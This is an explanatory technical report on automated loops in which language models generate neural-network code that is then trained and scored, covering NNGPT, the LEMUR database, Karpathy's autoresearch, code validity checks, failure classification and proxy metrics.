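# Automated loops in which language models generate neural networks, train them and learn from the scores

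## What the loop is and where it came from

Neural architecture search is the automated design of neural networks. In the form that spread between 2023 and 2026, a language model writes the code for a network, a separate program trains the network and scores its performance, and the score influences the next piece of code. Researchers have used such loops to design small image classifiers and small language models, among other things. The loops are attractive because a language model can write any network that fits in a Python file, whereas older search methods chose from options that people had defined beforehand. The difficulty is that the search relies on an automatically computed score, often measured after a very short training run.

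### Networks and how researchers measure them

A neural network consists of code and weights. The code defines a sequence of arithmetic operations, arranged in layers, that turns an input such as an image into an output such as a probability for each of ten classes. The weights are the numbers those operations use, and a network can have thousands to billions of them. A person or a language model first writes the code. Training then adjusts the weights, which usually start at random values.

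In each training step, the program passes a batch of labelled examples through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and an even guess among ten classes gives about 2.30. Accuracy, the share of examples the network classifies correctly, is easier to interpret, but it changes only when a prediction changes between right and wrong, so it can't be used to decide which way to shift the weights. Settings such as the size of each step are called hyperparameters. Chance elements, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, depend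 on a random seed.

Because a network can memorise its training examples, researchers evaluate it on examples it was not trained on. By convention, they fit the weights on the training set, compare networks on the validation set, and leave the test set untouched until the end. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, set aside 5,000 of the training images at random for validation, trained on the other 45,000, and computed the test score only once, for the network that had done best on validation.

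In an automated loop, a dataset's role depends on how the search uses it, not on its name. The selection set is the data whose scores decide which networks survive, and the held-out set is data that never influence a choice or a prompt. *Resource-Efficient Iterative LLM-Based NAS with Feedback Memory* (Gu, Ignatov and Timofte, 2026) calls the score that guides its search test accuracy in one place and validation accuracy in another, but the images used to compute that score are its selection set.

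The language model that writes the code is itself a trained network, and there are two ways to change what it produces, by prompting it or by fine-tuning it. A prompt is the text placed before the model's output, such as instructions, examples or earlier code. *EvoPrompting* (Chen, Dohan and So, 2023) explains that a prompt acts only while the model is generating and does not change its weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on chosen examples.

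### One turn of the loop

The loop has five steps: generate, check, train, score and feed back. The generator is the language model that writes or edits the code. A candidate is one generated network with its training settings, and the evaluator is the fixed program that checks, trains and scores each candidate. The following example of one iteration on CIFAR-10 is invented, but its settings are close to those of Gu and colleagues.

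In the generation step, the generator receives a prompt containing the task description, the code of the incumbent (the best-scoring candidate so far) and the incumbent's accuracy, 58.0%. The incumbent has two blocks of layers that each halve the image's height and width, and a final layer that turns the result into ten class scores. The generator returns a new file with a third block.

To check the candidate, the evaluator builds the network and passes two dummy images through it. The output should be two rows of ten numbers. After three halvings, a 32 by 32 image is 4 by 4, and the third block produces 128 values at each position, so the final layer must accept 128 × 4 × 4 = 2,048 numbers. The generator set this size correctly. If it had copied the incumbent's final layer, which accepts 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 numbers, the program would have stopped here with an error after using almost no computing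 time. The validity rate is the share of candidates that run and return a score.

*Train.* The evaluator trains the candidate for one epoch on 45,000 images. In batches of 128, that makes 352 updates of the weights.

*Score.* The candidate classifies 3,065 of the 5,000 validation images correctly, or 61.3%. This is a proxy score, which takes little compute to measure and stands in for the result of full training.

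*Feed back.* The candidate becomes the new incumbent because 61.3 is higher than 58.0, a rule this report calls keep-if-better. The next prompt contains the candidate's code and a line recording that adding a third block raised accuracy by 3.3 points. If the same change raised accuracy by only 2.5 points on held-out images, the overstatement (the gain on the selection set minus the gain on the held-out set) would be 0.8 points.

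A campaign is a whole search, from the first candidate to the last. Gu and colleagues ran a campaign of 2,000 iterations in about 18 hours on a single consumer graphics card, or about 32 seconds per iteration.

The invented iteration stored its result in the text of the next prompt and the code of the incumbent. A loop can also store results in the generator's own weights, by fine-tuning the generator on candidates that did well. Each place keeps different information. The incumbent's code preserves a successful change even if nobody knows why it worked, but it doesn't record failures. A feedback memory, the record of earlier attempts that goes into the prompt, can include failures and suspected causes, but only as many as fit, and clearing the prompt leaves the generator exactly as it was at the start. Changes to the weights remain after the prompt is cleared, but they require extra training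 and are hard to inspect. Gu and colleagues keep the generator's weights frozen and use the prompt and the incumbent's code.

### Before 2025

The early systems did the opposite and put the results into weights. Zoph and Le used a small network, the controller, to choose the shape of an image classifier one number at a time: filter height, filter width, number of filters, and so on for each layer. A second program built that classifier, trained it for 50 epochs and measured its validation accuracy. Accuracy offers no gradient to follow back into the controller, so Zoph and Le turned to reinforcement learning, which needs only a reward. They estimated the direction in which to move the controller's weights θ as

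$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_{\theta}\log P(a_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1};\theta)\,(R_k-b)$$

Here m is the number of networks in a batch, the a's are the T choices that define a network, R_k is the reward based on network k's validation accuracy, and b is a running average of earlier accuracies. Choices become more probable if they occur in better-than-average networks and less probable otherwise.

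The method worked, but it took a great deal of computation. The controller tried 12,800 networks, with 800 training at a time, and the best reached a test error of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, in line with the best human designs of the day. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) reports that this search used 800 GPUs for 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days (the footnote has "GPU-hours", evidently a slip). The paper reduced this to 500 GPUs for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days, by searching only for a small module and then stacking copies of it. The controller assembled the module from 13 permitted operations. Choosing at random from the same operations did only slightly worse than reinforcement learning, which suggests that much of the success came from the list of operations, which people had written.

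Gu and colleagues used 18 GPU-hours, about one thirty-thousandth of 22,400 GPU-days, but the comparison is mostly unfair. They trained each candidate for one epoch instead of 50, and their best CIFAR-10 accuracy, 71.5%, was measured after that single epoch, while the 3.65% error is from a fully trained network. Their 18 GPU-hours therefore produced only a ranking of briefly trained candidates.

Language models entered the field in 2023, and three early systems date from that year. In EvoPrompting, Chen and colleagues showed a language model the code of two networks, each labeled with its size and accuracy, and had it write a third to meet slightly better targets. Between rounds, they also used the scored candidates to tune a short learned prefix to the prompt. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) introduced OPRO, a more general method that adds each new solution and its score to the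 prompt for the next step. According to Gu and colleagues' summary, FunSearch applied the idea to programs for mathematical discovery and evolved them in several separate populations.

### NNGPT and its database, LEMUR

*NNGPT* (Kochnev, Khalid and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the two current systems that matter most here, a framework from the computer vision group at the University of Würzburg. The framework runs the loop around a shared database of networks. In each cycle, the program queries the database for networks that have done well on the task and builds a prompt from their code and a description of the dataset. The generator returns a new network with its training settings. A validator checks the format, repairs minor faults, and requests one new attempt if the structure is wrong. A training engine trains whatever passes and logs the outcome.

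The new network then enters the database, where a later query can retrieve it for use in a prompt. The logs also serve as training data for the generator, which is fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. Any strong entry in the database can act as the model to build on, so NNGPT has no single incumbent. Kochnev and colleagues report generating and training over 10,000 distinct networks, more than 5,000 of them through the language-model loop, using one 24-gigabyte graphics card at a time.

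The database is LEMUR. One evaluator can handle thousands of unrelated networks only if they share an interface, which *LEMUR Neural Network Dataset* (Torabi Goodarzi, Kochnev and colleagues, 2025) specifies. Every file contains a class named `Net`, which takes the input shape, the output shape and a dictionary of hyperparameters. Its `train_setup` method prepares the optimiser and the loss function, and its `learn` method trains the network. A further function lists the hyperparameters that the network accepts. The candidate therefore includes its own training procedure, while the framework supplies the data and the scoring code.

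A request to LEMUR returns a table. Each row gives the task, the dataset, the network's full code, the hyperparameters, the image preprocessing code, the training time, the accuracy and the epoch at which the framework measured that accuracy. The epoch is essential because a network that reaches 60% accuracy after one epoch is very different from one that reaches it after fifty.

LEMUR began with 136 implementations of 52 architectures and 41,131 recorded trials. By July 2026 it held over 14,000 architectures and more than 750,000 training records, according to *LEMUR 2* (Uzun, Khalid and colleagues, 2026). Language models wrote only some of the architectures. A genetic algorithm produced about 2,000 by varying AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. A program that changes the widths of layers in existing code produced roughly 1,000, and a template for self-repeating structures produced over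 1,200. These are variations on existing designs or on a single template, so the total indicates the collection's size better than its variety.

The loop uses LEMUR both to store models and as a source of training examples. *Closed-Loop LLM Discovery of Non-Standard Channel Priors in Vision Models* (2026) keeps every generated model there permanently. It also describes a cold-start problem, in which a generator cannot learn how layer widths affect accuracy because the database has too few examples of the relationship. The database was therefore filled with systematically generated variants before fine-tuning began.

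### autoresearch

The other system is much smaller. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released a repository in which a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, tries to improve the training of a small language model overnight. The README by Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, names three files that matter:

- `prepare.py` downloads the text, feeds it to the model and contains the evaluation. The agent must leave it alone.
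- `train.py` contains the model, the optimiser and the training procedure. The agent may change anything in it.
- `program.md` contains the agent's instructions in plain English. The human edits this one.

The agent changes `train.py`, trains for five minutes, looks at the score, keeps or discards the change, and starts again. That gives about 12 experiments an hour and about 100 a night. The loop stores its results mainly in the code of the best `train.py` so far, and it also keeps a log of experiments.

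*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) restates the rules and lists what is locked: the time budget, the evaluation function, the data and the installed software. A run that crashes or exceeds its memory counts as a failure, unless the agent can quickly correct an obvious bug. In both texts, the lock is a written instruction to the agent.

The score is validation bits per byte, where lower is better. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) gives the calculation:

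$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{\text{total cross-entropy over the validation text}}{\text{number of bytes in that text}\times\ln 2}$$

A language model predicts text in chunks called tokens. A model with longer tokens makes fewer and harder predictions, so comparing designs by loss per token would be unfair. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text removes this problem. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of about 0.991 for the starting script, with a model of about 50 million weights.

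Because the training time is fixed instead of the number of epochs, a change that makes each step faster lets the model see more text in five minutes. Speed and quality therefore both affect the score. Karpathy points out two drawbacks: the search finds the best model for a particular machine, and results from different machines are not comparable.

Kahn (2026) reported in *The Karpathy Loop*, an article for *Fortune*, that in Karpathy's own two-day run the agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements that together cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%. This transfer to a larger model is better evidence than the five-minute scores alone. Critics said this rediscovered AutoML, the established practice of automating model design and tuning. Karpathy answered that the older architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because a language model can write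 arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments.

Results on this task gave the critics some support. Ferreira and colleagues gave nine methods 24 hours of GPU time each, with three random seeds. A classical statistical optimiser, adjusting 14 settings that a script had extracted from `train.py`, reached 0.9768 on average. An agent free to rewrite the code reached 0.9814 with a mid-sized open model and 0.9770 with Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model of early 2026. The difference between the classical optimiser and the Claude agent is far smaller than the variation between seeds, so it is best read as a tie. The researchers helped the classical method by choosing the range for each setting by hand, and it could not propose changes outside those 14 settings.

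## Checking generated code and classifying failures

Much of the code that language models write fails to produce a network that can be trained. In the campaigns of Gu and colleagues, the validity rate ranged from 0.7% to 95.1%. An evaluator therefore needs tests that use little compute and stop faulty candidates early. It also needs to record the cause of each failure correctly, because that record can influence what the generator writes next.

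### The sequence of checks

The table traces a CIFAR-10 candidate from raw text to a score, with typical wordings for the messages. Python and PyTorch (the library most of these networks use) produce some of these messages automatically. The evaluator has to write the rest, because chance-level accuracy or a repeated program raises no error.

| Check | What it catches | Cost | Typical message |
|---|---|---|---|
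| Format and parsing | Missing code, unclosed brackets, no `Net` class | Milliseconds | "'(' was never closed" |
| Import and construction | Invented layers, wrong arguments, missing libraries | Seconds | "module 'torch.nn' has no attribute 'SelfAttention'" |
| Forward pass on dummy data | Layers that do not fit together, wrong output shape | Usually under a second | "expected output 2×10, got 2×100" |
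| Memory use | Networks too large for the graphics card | Seconds, usually at the start of training | "CUDA out of memory" |
| Time limit | Very slow networks, endless loops, stalled machines | The whole time limit | "stopped after 30 minutes" |
| Non-finite loss | Training that has broken down numerically | Training up to that step | "loss is NaN at step 40" |
| Accuracy no better than chance | Networks that learned nothing | A complete short training run | "accuracy 10.1%; chance is 10%" |
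| Duplicate | Code that the loop has already tried | Under a millisecond | "same code as candidate 212" |

The duplicate test comes last in the table because it needs the record of earlier candidates, but it takes so little compute that it should run before training.

Parsing reads the code without running it. Python's parser converts the text into a syntax tree, an outline of the program's structure, and the evaluator can search that tree for the required class and methods. Importing the file runs code, and constructing the network creates its layers, so invented components cause errors during construction. Uzun and colleagues found that smaller generators often used `nn.SelfAttention`, a layer that PyTorch does not have.

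The shape test on the dummy pass catches some faults that would never cause a crash. For example, a network with 1,000 outputs can train on ten classes without raising an error, because the loss function only requires every label to have a matching output.

A test with two dummy images gives little indication of whether training will run out of memory. Training in the loop of Gu and colleagues uses batches of 128 and has to keep each layer's intermediate results to compute the weight updates. In the experiments of Ferreira and colleagues, memory failures ended in under 30 seconds, compared with five minutes for a complete run. Timeouts waste more time. Gu and colleagues allow 30 minutes, and their average iteration took about 32 seconds, so a candidate that runs to the limit takes as long as about 55 average iterations.

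A loss becomes NaN ("not a number") after an undefined operation such as dividing zero by zero, and the value then spreads through the weights. The evaluator should test for NaN explicitly, because a network whose outputs are all NaN will usually still assign every image to the same class. This gives about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which looks like an ordinary failure to learn.

Chance-level accuracy is the most ambiguous result in the table because it could come from a bug, a bad learning rate, or a sound design that needs more than one epoch. On 5,000 images in ten classes, guessing gives an average accuracy of 10% with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, so a score of 10.5% is no evidence of learning.

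### Why the code runs in isolation

Once the evaluator imports the generated code, it is running a program that nobody has read. If that program ran in the same process as the loop, a crash could end the campaign and an infinite loop could stall it. Gu and colleagues start each training run in a separate process, which the loop can kill at the time limit. The operating system then reclaims its memory.

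Generated code can exhaust a machine's resources. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) analysed 86,726 generated programs that had failed to compile or run, and found that they often lacked the basic input validation or memory-safety checks that help prevent this. Those programs were written in compiled languages. Python prevents some of the memory errors involved, but a network written in Python can still request an array larger than the machine's memory.

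A candidate run in a separate process normally has the same permissions as the loop, so it could overwrite the database of results or the scoring code, by accident or otherwise. Protecting those files requires a sandbox, where the candidate can read only what it needs and write only to its own folder.

### What usually goes wrong

Most crashes come from mismatched array shapes. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepGroundRepair*, cite their earlier analysis of 3,677 failures from eight language models, in which these mismatches made up 77% of execution failures on average. The input size a layer must accept depends on all the layers before it, and the generator has to work it out without running any code.

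Misuse of the library is the other common source of errors, and its frequency depends on how well the generator has learned the library. Without help, the six models that Ma and colleagues tested used about 3 nonexistent names per 10 programs in PyTorch and about 10 per 10 in PaddlePaddle, which is less widely used. These models had 3 to 27 billion parameters, so the strongest generators of late 2026 probably make far fewer such mistakes.

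Crash counts miss code that runs but is wrong. *Deep-Bench* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested generated code against the unit tests of 520 functions from real deep-learning projects. The code deviated from the prompt more often than general-purpose generated code does, and arithmetic and logical errors were a frequent new category. Code from GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, passed all the tests for 31% of the functions and for 26% of those that construct a model. Those scores are out of date, but the error categories still matter because code that deviates from its prompt can pass every check in the table above.

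### A shape error and its repair

Suppose that a candidate has two convolutional blocks, groups of layers that slide small filters over the image. The second block outputs 64 channels of 8 by 8 values, or 4,096 values per image, but the next layer expects 1,024:

```python
# in __init__, which creates the layers
self.classifier = nn.Linear(1024, 10)

# in forward, which applies them
x = self.block2(x)          # 2 x 64 x 8 x 8
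x = torch.flatten(x, 1)     # 2 x 4096
return self.classifier(x)
```

The candidate parses and constructs without trouble, then fails on the two dummy images:

```
RuntimeError: mat1 and mat2 shapes cannot be multiplied (2x4096 and 1024x10)
```

The first matrix holds the two images as rows of 4,096 values, and the second holds the layer's weights. Multiplying them requires the first matrix to have as many columns as the second has rows. The error class is "shape mismatch", and the fault is in the candidate's code.

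Python's traceback lists the calls that were in progress when the error occurred. It ends inside PyTorch's own code, and the last line it gives from the candidate's file is the one in `forward` that applies the classifier. The wrong number is in `__init__`. This separation is typical: Ma and colleagues examined 120 failures by hand and found that the reported location differed from the real cause in 94.2% of them. A useful repair prompt therefore adds the measured shapes and the line that defines the layer:

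```
The network failed a forward pass on two images of shape 3x32x32.
Error class: shape mismatch.
Error: mat1 and mat2 shapes cannot be multiplied (2x4096 and 1024x10)
Location: self.classifier(x) in forward.
Measured shapes: block2 output 2x64x8x8; flattened 2x4096.
Definition in __init__: self.classifier = nn.Linear(1024, 10)
Correct the mismatch. Do not add, remove or reorder blocks.
Return the complete file.
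```

Repairs succeed much more often when the language model receives the measured shapes. Ma and colleagues compared two forms of repair on the same faulty programs. Both identified the faulty layer to the model, but only one also supplied the shapes and related documentation. Of 121 PyTorch programs with shape errors, the version with shapes fixed 50 and the other fixed 15. Neither fully repaired any of the 30 programs in which two branches of a network failed to merge. In 13 of those, the version with shapes fixed the original error but exposed another further along, which supports allowing more than one attempt.

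A repair can also change the design. Since 1,024 is 64 × 4 × 4, the code may be missing a third halving of the image. Changing 1,024 to 4,096 gives a working network with two halvings, while inserting a pooling layer, which shrinks the image, gives one with three. If the candidate's description mentions three halvings, the first repair produces valid code that doesn't match it. Ma and colleagues tried to measure such changes by counting how many repaired programs kept the same number of lines. With repair from the traceback alone, 81% of the PyTorch programs did, compared with 96% under their full method. Line count is a crude measure, since changing one number can alter a network completely, but the difference suggests that a model with less information rewrites more of the program.

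### Clean-up rules and limits on repair

Fixed rules can repair some faults without a language model. LEMUR 2 first applies such rules, which Uzun and colleagues list, to the code for its image-captioning networks, which write a sentence describing a picture. A program finds the most likely complete block of Python, preferring one that contains the `Net` class, and discards the surrounding text. It removes formatting marks and any reasoning the model has written out, makes sure essential imports appear exactly once, and closes brackets left open at the end of the file. It also replaces the function that lists the hyperparameters with one that returns only the learning rate and momentum.

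The last rule changes the candidate itself. The prompt tells the generator to list only those two settings, but if a network also reads a third, such as a dropout rate, it may crash later with an error that does not mention the replacement. A log of what the clean-up changed would make such a crash easier to explain.

After the clean-up, a parser checks the syntax and the required structure. If the code fails, the program sends it back to the language model with the error message and a strict repair prompt. It does this at most twice and then discards the candidate. Candidates that pass count as successful if they train for three epochs without a runtime error or NaN and produce a finite score. Uzun and colleagues obtained 357 networks by this standard. A network can meet it and still perform poorly. The best of the 357 scored 0.119 after three epochs on BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with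 human captions, while a hand-built network scored 0.325.

NNGPT's generator returns a more structured output, a specification with separate fields for the architecture, the hyperparameters and the training procedure. Kochnev and colleagues check it with Pydantic, a Python library that compares data with a declared list of fields and types. If the structure is wrong, for example because a field is missing, NNGPT allows one new attempt. LEMUR 2 sends the faulty code back for correction, which tends to preserve the design, whereas generating again may produce a different network. Neither paper tests other limits on the number of attempts, so the choice of one or two rests on common sense and the need to limit computation.

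### Removing duplicates

Generators produce duplicate networks, and training the same network again wastes time. *Enhancing LLM-Based Neural Network Generation* (Duvvuri, Vysyaraju and colleagues, 2025) describes how NNGPT detects duplicates. The program deletes all whitespace from the code, computes an MD5 hash (a short fingerprint of the text) and looks for the hash in the database. The check takes less than a millisecond, about a hundredth of the time needed to compare syntax trees, and it rejected roughly 5% of candidates.

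Catching a duplicate saves an estimated two to three GPU-hours. That figure fits Places365, a large image collection on which one epoch took 180 minutes. In a loop like that of Gu and colleagues, a duplicate would take about half a minute, so the test still saves more time than it takes, but the saving is far smaller.

The test ignores only differences in spacing. Renaming a variable or adding a comment changes the fingerprint, so the evaluator trains the same network again. The test can also mistake different networks for duplicates, because indentation has meaning in Python. Moving the line that applies a block out of a loop can change the network without changing the text that remains once whitespace is removed. Duvvuri and colleagues report no false matches among 4,033 generated architectures, so such errors are rare in practice.

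### What a validity rate measures

Gu and colleagues ran three generators on three image collections, with the following validity rates:

| Generator | Iterations | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 2,000 | 76.0% | 95.1% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2,000 | 18.8% | 53.2% | 32.1% |
| GLM-5 | 100 | 91.0% | 85.0% | 81.0% |

The three generators do poorly on different collections, so these rates do not mainly measure the difficulty of the task. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have images of the same size and need almost the same code, with 10 outputs for the first and 100 for the second. Yet Qwen's rate nearly triples from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. Gu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek did better on CIFAR-100 because the feedback loop becomes more effective as the model gains experience with similar images. That explanation is hard to accept for separate campaigns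 with frozen weights, unless the feedback memory carried over from one to the next.

A better explanation is that the iterations within a campaign depend on one another. Each prompt contains the results of recent attempts, so one failure can lead to many more. The 0.7% success rate is the clearest case. According to Gu and colleagues, every DeepSeek iteration on ImageNette after the first 30 ended in an error. All 13 successes therefore came from the first 30 attempts, a rate of 43%, and the next 1,970 attempts failed. Gu and colleagues attribute this to "context retention failures" triggered by the larger, 160-by-160-pixel images. But the generator had already written valid code for this task, so the likely cause is the state of the loop, perhaps a memory that contained only errors. Restarting from an empty memory would have tested this.

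Qwen's 18.8% on CIFAR-10 is harder to interpret. The same campaign produced the highest accuracy of the three, and Gu and colleagues infer that Qwen attempted ambitious designs that often failed. The paper does not count failures by class, which would help to check this, since ambitious designs should fail mostly on shapes and memory, and careless ones on syntax and format. GLM-5, by far the largest of the three models, was reliable on all three collections, which suggests that the choice of generator affects reliability. But it ran for only 100 iterations, and Gu and colleagues also tested it with a longer prompt containing more examples, so its results are not strictly comparable with the others.

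A model's results also depend on whether it rewrites code or only chooses settings. Ferreira and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, try both to improve the same training script. When it rewrote the code, 87% to 94% of trials failed, mostly with runtime errors. When it only chose values for 14 settings, it performed about as well as a small open model.

A published rate can also mislead if it uses the wrong denominator. Kochnev and colleagues report 3,394 valid networks from prompts with one supporting example and 7 from prompts with six, and they describe the latter as a 99.8% failure rate. That percentage is the drop from 3,394 to 7. It is a true failure rate only if both settings had 3,394 attempts and the one-example prompt never failed.

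### Faults of the candidate, the evaluator and the hardware

The same symptom can have different causes. A mismatched layer is an error in the candidate, and it should be reported to the generator. Evaluator errors, such as a bug in the checking code, and hardware errors, such as a lost connection to the graphics card, give the generator no information about neural networks.

Automated checks can themselves be faulty. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) presents a library of 18 automatic checks for PyTorch networks. The first version passed its own tests and a trial on random networks, but it reported failures in 21 of 103 healthy models from widely used libraries. Most came from seven defects in the tool, such as treating a weight with a zero gradient as an optimiser error. After these were fixed, the tool reported failures in 4 models, and one of those failures was a real bug. An automated loop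 using the first version would have rejected sound designs and steered the generator away from them.

Faults in the environment can also be mistaken for errors in the code. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system that develops recommendation models for production. Some of its training runs stopped because the system library libjvm was missing, and the program that sorts failures recorded this as a code error. The corrected version records an environment error, so the run can be retried. Before adopting such a correction, the system tests it on archived failures and on successful runs to check that it does not break decisions that were already right. Infrastructure failures do not trigger automatic follow-up experiments on performance.

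Memory errors are harder to classify. In the setup of Gu and colleagues, the generator and the candidate share one 24-gigabyte card, so a network that runs out of memory there could train normally on an empty card. An accurate label for this failure is "too large for the memory available here" rather than "bad architecture".

Timeouts need the most care because a candidate can time out for reasons unrelated to its design. Suppose the generator adds skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it, and training exceeds the 30-minute limit only because another job slowed the machine. If the loop records the candidate as a failure, the next prompt links skip connections with a timeout, and the generator may avoid a useful technique. Fine-tuning on such records can also carry the mistake into the generator's weights.

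Rerunning both the candidate and the incumbent, which is known to work, can usually identify the cause of a timeout. If the candidate finishes on the second attempt, the fault was temporary. If the incumbent also times out, the problem is in the evaluator or the machine. The candidate should be classified as too slow only if it times out again and the incumbent finishes.

### Three ways to record a failure

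The simplest option is to discard the failed candidate. This keeps the prompt short and free of false information, but the generator learns nothing from the failure and may make the same mistake in the next iteration. Gu and colleagues criticise earlier systems such as OPRO and FunSearch for dropping poor solutions from the prompt.

Returning the error text can help the generator fix its code. Gu and colleagues' loop sends the message to a second role, the Prompt Improver, which diagnoses the problem and suggests a change. The loop also keeps the outcome in its feedback memory, like any other result. Returning the error text works well for faults with a specific cause, such as the mismatch between 4,096 and 1,024. It works less well when the message points to the wrong line or the fault lies elsewhere. If the memory is short, a run of errors can also push out every successful example.

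A penalty score represents a failure as a number. Ferreira and colleagues record runs that exhaust memory as 100.0 bits per byte, when working models score about 1. Classical optimisers need this because they use numerical scores and cannot interpret error messages. The penalty is finite so that every method can process it, and bad enough to steer the search away from that region. However, such a large value can distort averages. Nine results of 0.98 and one of 100 average 10.9, so a method that averages nearby results may avoid good settings next to a bad one. A method that uses only the ranking is not affected. The score also doesn't identify the cause of a failure, so an evaluator that gives 100.0 to a network connection failure steers the optimiser away from a good setting.

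Ferreira and colleagues tested two versions of LLAMBO, which uses a language model to predict how settings will perform. The original design shows failed trials to the model, while a later software version hides them. The later version ran out of memory more often, but the two versions also differ in other ways, so hiding failed trials may not be the cause.

A loop can combine these options by logging every failure, returning the error text to the generator if the candidate caused the failure, and retrying the run without reporting it to the generator if the hardware did.

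### Code that runs but does something else

The most misleading candidates pass every check. Suppose the generator's summary lists a new attention block, a layer that lets distant parts of an image influence one another, but the code creates the block in `__init__` and never uses it in `forward`. The network trains normally, and its accuracy happens to be 0.4 points higher than the current best network's. The loop then wrongly records the gain as an effect of attention.

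Gwardys measured how well common tests detect such silent failures by inserting 17 kinds of bug into healthy models, including unused layers, inputs that never reach the network and optimisers that omit the last layer. A basic test that runs one training step and checks for a finite loss caught between 0% and 3% of them. Another popular test, training on a single batch and checking whether the loss falls, caught 22% to 24%, because most of these bugs do not prevent learning and the loss still falls. The 18 checks together caught 78%, including on 191 models not used to develop the tool.

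One simple check is to look for weights that receive no gradient, which would expose the unused attention block. Another is to test whether the loss before training is close to the loss from giving every class equal probability. A third is to replace one image in a batch and see whether the outputs for the other images change. This check found that GCViT, an image classifier in the widely used timm library, had a bug that assigned information from one image to another. A candidate with this bug could get a different score just because the evaluator used a different batch size.

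The median check takes one second, compared with 32 seconds for an iteration. The 78% figure overstates the protection because it comes from bugs that Gwardys chose to insert. Of 28 real PyTorch bugs reproduced from Stack Overflow, only 3 were of a kind that such a tool could detect before training. Many of the others were crashes, or problems with data, metrics or settings.

Checking whether a network matches its description requires reading the description, so no general test can do it. AgentX-Model, the system of Yang and colleagues, therefore starts each round with a written plan that links the intended change to observable tests. A plan for the attention block might require that the block's weights receive gradients and that its output reaches the classifier. If the change replaces a part, the proposal must also name the part to remove. Otherwise the agent might keep both parts and test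 a different idea. After a smoke test, a separate step judges whether the code matches the plan. The system then checks that the code cited in this verdict exists, that the promised observations are implemented, and that the conclusion follows from them. It sends any faults back for a limited number of revisions. If faults remain, the system stores a failure record and does not train the model.

Plans can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues generated new plans for 40 published methods that had caused trouble before, and a language-model judge rated only 72.5% of the first drafts faithful to the method. Four left out a required mechanism with no note of the omission. With revised instructions, fidelity rose to 95% and no plan had an unnoted omission. The revision was based on earlier failures with the same 40 methods, so the improvement on new methods could be smaller.

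## Training a candidate and measuring it

After a candidate passes the checks, the evaluator trains it briefly and summarizes the result in a few numbers. The loop compares candidates only by these numbers, so its usefulness depends on whether short runs rank networks in the same order as long ones. The evidence that they do is weaker than several of the papers suggest.

### What the evaluator holds fixed

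Gu and colleagues hold almost everything fixed. Every candidate trains for one epoch with SGD (stochastic gradient descent), the basic method of adjusting weights after each batch, with a momentum of 0.9, which carries most of each step over into the next. The program crops and flips the images in each batch at random. The learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, starts at 0.01 and falls along a cosine curve:

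$$\eta_t=\frac{0.01}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

Here t is the number of steps so far and T is the total in the schedule. The random seed is always 43, which makes a run repeatable but does not remove luck, because the same random numbers produce different starting weights in networks of different shapes.

A network's accuracy after one epoch depends on the learning-rate schedule. If T covers only that epoch, the learning rate falls almost to zero by the end, and the small final steps usually raise accuracy. In a 50-epoch run with the same formula, the rate after one epoch is still 99.9% of its starting value. The same network can therefore have different accuracies after a complete one-epoch run and after the first epoch of a longer run, so a database with both needs to record each run's planned length.

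Other evaluators hold fewer training settings fixed. The agent in autoresearch may change the optimiser and the batch size, so the score reflects both the network and its training recipe. *Delta-Based Neural Architecture Search* (Adhikari, Timofte and Ignatov, 2026) takes an intermediate approach. Its generators write short edits to existing LEMUR networks, and each edited network trains for one epoch with the original network's hyperparameters and image preprocessing.

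Their best CIFAR-10 network reached 85.5% after one epoch, which they compare with Gu and colleagues' one-epoch score of 71.5%. The 14-point gap is poor evidence that writing edits works better than writing whole files, because the training recipes differ and the edits started from established networks.

### What it records

Classifiers are usually scored by accuracy, but the loss also reflects how much probability the network gives the correct class. Suppose two networks each classify 6 of 10 images correctly. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on those six images and 0.01 on the other four, for an average loss of 1.91. The second gives it 0.5 on the six and 0.2 on the four, for an average loss of 1.06. The first network's loss is higher because it is confidently wrong on four images. Recording accuracy and loss after every epoch gives learning curves, which show whether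 the network was still improving when training stopped.

The evaluator can also record the parameter count (the number of weights), peak memory, time per step and total training time. These measures aren't interchangeable. Two networks with equal parameter counts, for example, can differ greatly in speed. A convolution with 3 by 3 filters, 64 input channels and 64 output channels has 36,864 weights whatever the image size, but it needs about 38 million multiplications on a 32 by 32 grid and 2.4 million on an 8 by 8 grid.

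For language models, the score in autoresearch is bits per byte. Dividing both totals in its formula by the number of tokens gives an equivalent version with averages, where the loss is in nats (units of the natural logarithm):

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{\text{nats per token}}{\ln 2\times\text{bytes per token}}$$

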